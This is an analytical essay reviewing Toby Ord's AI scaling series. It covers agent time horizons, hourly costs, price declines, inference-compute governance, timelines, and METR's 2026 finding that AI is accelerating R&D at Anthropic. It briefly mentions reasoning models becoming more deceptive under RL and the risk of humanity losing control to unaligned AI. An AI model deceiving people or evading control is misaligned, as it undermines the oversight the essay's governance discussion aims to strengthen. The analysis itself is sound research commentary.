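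The data can't show which curve is right. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve each gave the better fit for seven models, and the logistic fitted slightly better overall. The two agree closely for success rates between 20% and 80%, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

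Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart where failures are very rare would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has a few hundred. At 99% reliability, an agent would fail about two of 228 tasks, so a couple of broken tasks could double the apparent failure rate. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to measure how long people take to do them.

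It is also unclear whether agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton suggests that they succeed by overcoming problems along the way, but GPT-5's results point to another explanation. If a model can always do some tasks and never do others, its success rate will fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts, even if it never corrects an error. METR's data record whether an agent succeeded on tasks of different lengths, and Hamilton's curve doesn't use any information about when during a task the agent went wrong.

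The difference affects the cost of retrying a task until an agent succeeds. On a task ten times the 50% horizon, the half-life formula implies about 1,000 attempts per success, while the Weibull with k at 0.6 implies 16. In the forum replies collected as *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord agreed with a reader that retries wouldn't be worth the cost on tasks much longer than the horizon, but warned that Hamilton's finding might change the calculation. Sixteen attempts could be affordable if checking the answers is cheap, but retrying wouldn't help at all on a task like those GPT-5 always failed.

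### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Longer horizons are of little commercial use if an agent costs more than an engineer for the same work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (22 December 2025), Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly it works.

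Ord couldn't work out what AI agents cost from METR's total bills, because METR wants to know the best a model can do and so keeps spending until performance levels off, and sometimes long afterwards. He instead used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5 that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

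The line that just touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the point where they meet the sweet spot. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon up to that point, after which each extra dollar buys less. He places the saturation point where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so that a 1% longer horizon costs 10% more. He admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

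| | Lower-cost point on the curve | Nearer the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour (sweet spot) | $13 an hour (start of its plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour (45-minute tasks) | $120 an hour (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 an hour (sweet spot) | $350 an hour (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human engineer | $120 an hour | Roughly the same |

The hourly figures make it hard to see how fast the cost of a task grows with its length. GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so the cost rises 24-fold while the length less than triples. o3 costs about $525 for a task at its full horizon and still fails half the time.

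Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. In his essay, Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend came from spending that could not keep growing, and practical use would fall further and further behind the trend. In his forum replies, he more cautiously called the result weak evidence of a noisy trend.

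The caution is justified because METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's costs, and Ord suspected that the true figures were several times lower. At a third of the estimate, o3's $350 would fall to about $117, just under the human rate. He also had data for only a few models, and did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line. Some curves jumped at the end because a model did not submit its answer until its budget had nearly run out.

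Ryan Greenblatt raised a more basic problem in the forum discussion. METR drew the curves by cutting agents off at different spending levels, without asking them to work cheaply. An agent told that it had only $5 might plan differently and do better than one stopped without warning at $5. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best result possible for each budget. Agents that finish early also spend less than the cut-off, so dividing the cut-off by the horizon can overstate the cost of a typical completed task.

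The way METR measures task length may also exaggerate the bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, but that longer tasks get steadily harder. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may partly explain why horizons rise quickly at low budgets and then stall. Ord's evidence is much stronger for the claim that a given model gets expensive near its limit than for the claim that each generation costs more per hour than the last.

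### Newer abilities and falling prices

All the models Ord compared were at the frontier when they came out. In its reply of February 2026, Epoch AI accepted that such models could be expensive at first but doubted that they would stay expensive. It cited results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

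Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Developers can reduce costs by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them on better chips with more efficient software. Epoch AI warned that models may need to be a certain minimum size to be useful, and that imitation tends to make small models brittle in ways that benchmarks miss.

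In Epoch AI's later price study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found an even faster decline. They tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks, which fell about 13-fold a year on average. The rate was 75-fold a year when a score was new and 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

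In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, o3 scored 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond at 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna later matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. Roodman and Bye put the gap at just under 18 months, but they seem to have used the release date of the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 came out in April 2025, so if that was indeed the model tested, the drop took closer to 15 months. Either way, the price fell far faster than their average.

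These falling prices are compatible with Ord's rising ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the longest task that agents can do becomes four times longer each year, and its hourly cost on arrival doubles. Once an ability exists, its price falls tenfold a year, at the top of Epoch AI's February range. The hourly costs are then:

| Human time for the task | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
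|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $100 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 16 hours | Not possible | $200 | $20 | $2 |
| 64 hours | Not possible | Not possible | $400 | $40 |

The newest ability costs more each year, while every older one gets cheaper. If human labor costs $120 an hour, the 4-hour task is worth automating as soon as agents can do it. The wait is about three months for the 16-hour task and about six months for the 64-hour task. This delay grows, as Ord predicted, but only by about 3.6 months for each year of progress. Affordable agents would therefore move through the same task lengths as the frontier at about three quarters of its speed.

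Ord had already said in his December essay that users would have to wait for prices to fall, so he and Epoch AI disagree mainly about how long. With prices falling this fast, the wait should usually be months. It would be longer for an ability that at first costs 1,000 times as much as a human, or where prices fall more slowly than they do on benchmarks.

### What benchmark prices leave out

The cost of finished work from agents may well fall more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score. A reader called Mira commented under Roodman and Bye's article that real work also requires retries, supporting software, checks and a person to approve the result, and that the total cost probably falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Suppose an agent spends $100 on an eight-hour task, an engineer needs an hour to check the result at $120, and half the attempts fail. Finishing the task then takes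 two attempts and two checks on average, which cost $440. If the agent's price falls 13-fold, or 92%, the total falls only 42%, to about $255. That is still less than the $960 it would cost to have the engineer do the task.

Prices can also differ from the cost of providing the service. Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. Some work has no AI price yet because no model does it well enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

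The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes figures closer to the cost of a completed agent task. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at 2.5 times the per-token price of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found that the new model used only a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so each task cost about the same, and it scored two points higher. It also matched Claude Fable 5's score at less than half the cost per task. On the firm's broader intelligence index, however, GPT-6 Astra only equalled its predecessor's score, and its token savings did not offset the higher price.

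These results are evidence against a simple rule that each new frontier agent costs more for the same work, at least in coding. They can't be used to test Ord's claim about hourly costs directly, because that would also require knowing how long each task takes a person.

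## What the series implies for timelines, governance and existential risk

Ord's conclusions about the future are harder to check than his cost estimates, which come from curves and prices. The conclusions rest on forecasts by experts who disagree and on reasoning about who will pay for compute and when. His views on existential risk predate the scaling series. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. The largest single source was unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with ours, at about 1 in 10. In an interview that year, he explained the 1 in 10 as the product of two guesses: a 1 in 2 chance that AI surpasses humanity this century, and a 1 in 5 chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

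In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord described changes for better and for worse. The leading AI systems were now language models that had learned from human writing, which he found more reassuring than the game-playing RL agents he had worried about in *The Precipice*. Companies had begun to race each other, which was worse, but governments had started to pay attention. Some of the reassurance faded when companies returned to RL to build reasoning models. Ord discussed that return, and the increase in deception that came with it, in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2025.

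Ord's scaling essays don't give a new probability of existential catastrophe from AI, but the timelines he published in March 2026 imply a 90% chance that transformative AI arrives within 100 years. If that figure replaces the 50% in his 2020 calculation and the 1 in 5 stays the same, the risk from AI rises from 10% to 18%. Ord has not endorsed this result, and the 50% was for a slightly different event. Still, the calculation shows that a ten-year delay would do little to lower a risk measured over a century unless people used the time to prepare.

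### If customers pay for the extra inference

Ord wrote *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025, when reports of stalled pretraining suggested that developers would spend more on inference instead. He argued that the consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference to let a finished model think longer each time a customer uses it, or use it internally to train the next model.

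Using much more compute for inference would make the arrival of human-level AI less abrupt. Once a company has trained a frontier model, it can use the same chips to run the model, and Dario Amodei has estimated that they could run millions of copies. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the chips can run only 1% as many, and each copy costs more. Ord had expected the first human-level systems to be much cheaper than human workers, so that their owner could put them to work at once and spend the profits on more chips. With heavy inference, they might at first cost more than human workers. Researchers could then study them, and show them to world leaders, before they transformed society.

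Falling prices limit how long this would last. If prices fall tenfold a year, a system that starts out 100 times too expensive becomes affordable in two years. That is still a useful warning period, but a short time for writing laws.

Heavy inference would also make a model's weights (its learned parameters) less valuable to steal. A thief would avoid the cost of training the model but would still have to pay to run it. For the same reason, models whose weights anyone can download would be less useful and less dangerous.

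The cost of running stolen weights matters less if the thief needs only a few answers. Ord (2025) added this point to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* when he revised it for GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance. He noted that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon could afford a great deal of inference on a handful of questions, so more models would be capable enough to be dangerous. He therefore wrote in October that inference scaling only "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights.

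Access would also become less equal. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version of its models that runs longest before answering. Governments would learn less from watching the largest data centres, because companies can spread inference over many sites.

### Why training-compute thresholds leak

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act sets a line at 10^25 FLOP, while California's safety law and a US executive order, since rescinded, chose 10^26. Ord offers a rule of thumb for how far inference can carry a model past such a line:

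effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is well below both lines. With 10,000 times the usual inference, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. By the same rule, it needs about 27 times the usual inference to match a model at the EU's line, and about 720 times to match one at California's.

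The weight of 0.7 is rough. The studies behind it suggest values from 0.5 to 1, which put the example between 10^26 and 10^28. Many methods of using extra inference also stop helping after a few orders of magnitude, so a small model may not benefit from 10,000 times as much. The main evidence that this limit was rising was OpenAI's o3, which could benefit from 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

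In February Ord said that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of regulating models by training compute. Regulators could count inference compute as well, but the same model would then fall above or below the threshold depending on how someone used it. By October he said only that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds, and that regulators need not abandon them. Large models also benefit from more inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still have used a lot of training compute.

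The October position is better. Ord's example shows that a threshold misses some dangerous models, but that is no reason to stop examining the ones it catches. He suggested that regulators also test what models can do when given a large inference budget. EU law already allows this, because the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. California's law has no such provision.

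### If the lab spends it on training

The other possibility could bring transformative AI sooner. Ord's model for it is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. It began with a neural network that suggested moves for a given position. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to explore moves and countermoves, and so played better than the network alone. This step is called amplification. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of the search directly, which is called distillation. The better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

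By Ord's count, DeepMind repeated this loop about 1,160 times in 40 days. The final program had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players and 3,739 for the earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Even with the search switched off, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training with search had given the network much of the benefit of searching, without the extra computation during play.

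A company could try the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training a new model to reach the same answers without the reasoning, and repeating the process. If this worked, the high running costs in Ord's other scenario would be temporary, and a small team might improve its models very quickly. Ord listed many ways it could fail, such as each round needing a larger model or progress stopping after a few rounds. In October he added that nobody had yet seen a lab make the method work for language models, and that it might succeed only in fields such as mathematics and coding.

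Ord's worry about governance doesn't depend on this method. The EU counts compute used inside training towards its threshold, but oversight begins only when a company puts the model on the market. A lab could therefore make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. The public could not try the model, politicians would have no reason to react, and the eventual release would be a greater shock. Ord concluded that governments should require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and what improvements they plan.

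### How much longer, and for whom

When Ord introduced his essay on the poor returns to RL in October 2025, he wrote that the finding "lengthens timelines" but did not say by how many years. Answering readers the following February, he described growth in compute as a tailwind that had driven much of AI progress since 2020, and guessed that its strength would halve. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable amount from 2027, but said a new way of using compute might arrive in time to keep progress going.

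Halving the growth in compute would slow AI progress by much less than half. If the fourfold yearly growth that Ord used for pretraining compute halves on a logarithmic scale, it becomes twofold, and effective compute grows sixfold a year instead of twelvefold. Progress measured in orders of magnitude is then 28% slower, so an advance that would have taken five years takes about seven.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* presents the essays as a case for longer timelines but still predicts "immense growth". Its estimate assumes that AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms would still contribute a factor of 3 a year and better hardware a factor of 1.4, for a combined tenfold increase every 1.6 years. That is a little more than half the pace of twelvefold annual growth. The estimate holds only if algorithms keep improving without ever-larger training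 runs to test them on.

Ord published his own forecast for transformative AI in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, basing it on the disagreement among experts rather than on the scaling series. He argued that well-informed people have given very different dates for years, so anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. He also pointed out that the experts' individual forecasts are wide. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years.

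Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is among the best-known proponents of short timelines. Ord reports Kokotajlo's median as 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of AI reaching that level by then, and his 80% interval extends past 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord, Kokotajlo and Erdil are forecasting different events, so their medians can't be compared exactly. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts had moved closer together since 2023, as Kokotajlo's became later and Erdil's earlier.

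Ord bases his practical advice on the wide range of dates in his forecast. He thinks governments should prepare for transformative AI in the next few years, when the world is least ready for it. People who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so by his numbers it keeps 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to come in time. He adds that other companies and governments may be in charge by 2035, which could make plans that depend on today's leaders useless.

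### Faster progress in 2026

Progress during the rest of 2026 seriously challenged this outlook. AI systems proved a series of long-open mathematical results, which few people would expect from a technology that was running out of ways to improve. But Ord had told readers in February that RL's gains were largely limited to skills that companies can check and care enough about to train, so benchmarks had become a worse guide to other skills. Because a computer can check a proof, the mathematics results show how far AI can improve at checkable skills, and they don't contradict that part of his view.

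METR's assessment of Anthropic is a more direct challenge. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

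Ord had expected progress to slow slightly in 2026, but at Anthropic it sped up. His larger forecast, that progress will slow appreciably from 2027, is still open. His analysis of compute may also be right even if his timelines are too long. He had said that AI researchers would matter more as compute brought smaller gains, but he wrote little in the series about what would happen if AI took over much of their work.

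The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's best estimate from AECI, Anthropic's capability index, is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

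That drop might mean Anthropic was partly catching up. Its scores had begun to rise faster only in late 2025, well after OpenAI's. A company that adopts a rival's method late will improve quickly for a while even if AI does none of its research. METR offers two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But catching up can't be the full explanation if the whole industry sped up by a factor of 1.4.

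METR's figure also measures something much narrower than Ord's test for transformative AI, which requires the general rate of scientific and technological progress to double. METR found a doubling in how fast one company's models improve on tasks with clear answers, and says the link to wider abilities is uncertain.

Even so, the finding surprised people who already expected fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be helping each researcher far more than the overall figure suggests. Ord's pretraining numbers illustrate this. Progress is twelvefold a year, with fourfold coming from compute and threefold from better methods. Doubling that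 pace means growing 144-fold a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, better methods have to supply a factor of 36 instead of 3, which is more than three times their old pace on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra's own estimate for this step is a factor of two to three. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and she calculates that if compute and labour matter equally, making progress in methods two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of twelve. Her model is very simple, but if it is even roughly right, AI already does a large part of the work that Ord's argument leaves to human researchers. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, much earlier than most outside researchers had projected.

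Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment strongly favours shorter timelines but is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating after AI has fully automated the research. Anthropic reached about twice its old speed without running short of compute for experiments, which counts against the view that compute is already a tight limit, though it could become one later. Some new methods may also work only in training runs larger than any so far. If many are like that, the steep costs Ord described would slow automated researchers as well as human ones.

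Outsiders will struggle to tell which is happening. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and in Mowshowitz's account the public models alone could look like a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ord warned in February 2025 that progress might move out of public view, and he was right, though no public evidence shows that an AlphaGo-style loop was the cause.

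The assessment is a good reason to put the chance of transformative AI within five years above the 1 in 5 that Ord gave in March. It is a weaker reason to discard his later dates, because a speed-up inside AI companies could still be limited by compute, or fail to carry over to work that can't be checked automatically. His practical advice would change gradually as the probability rose. If the chance were 1 in 2, his five-year book would keep half its expected value instead of 80%, and preparing for an early arrival would become more urgent.
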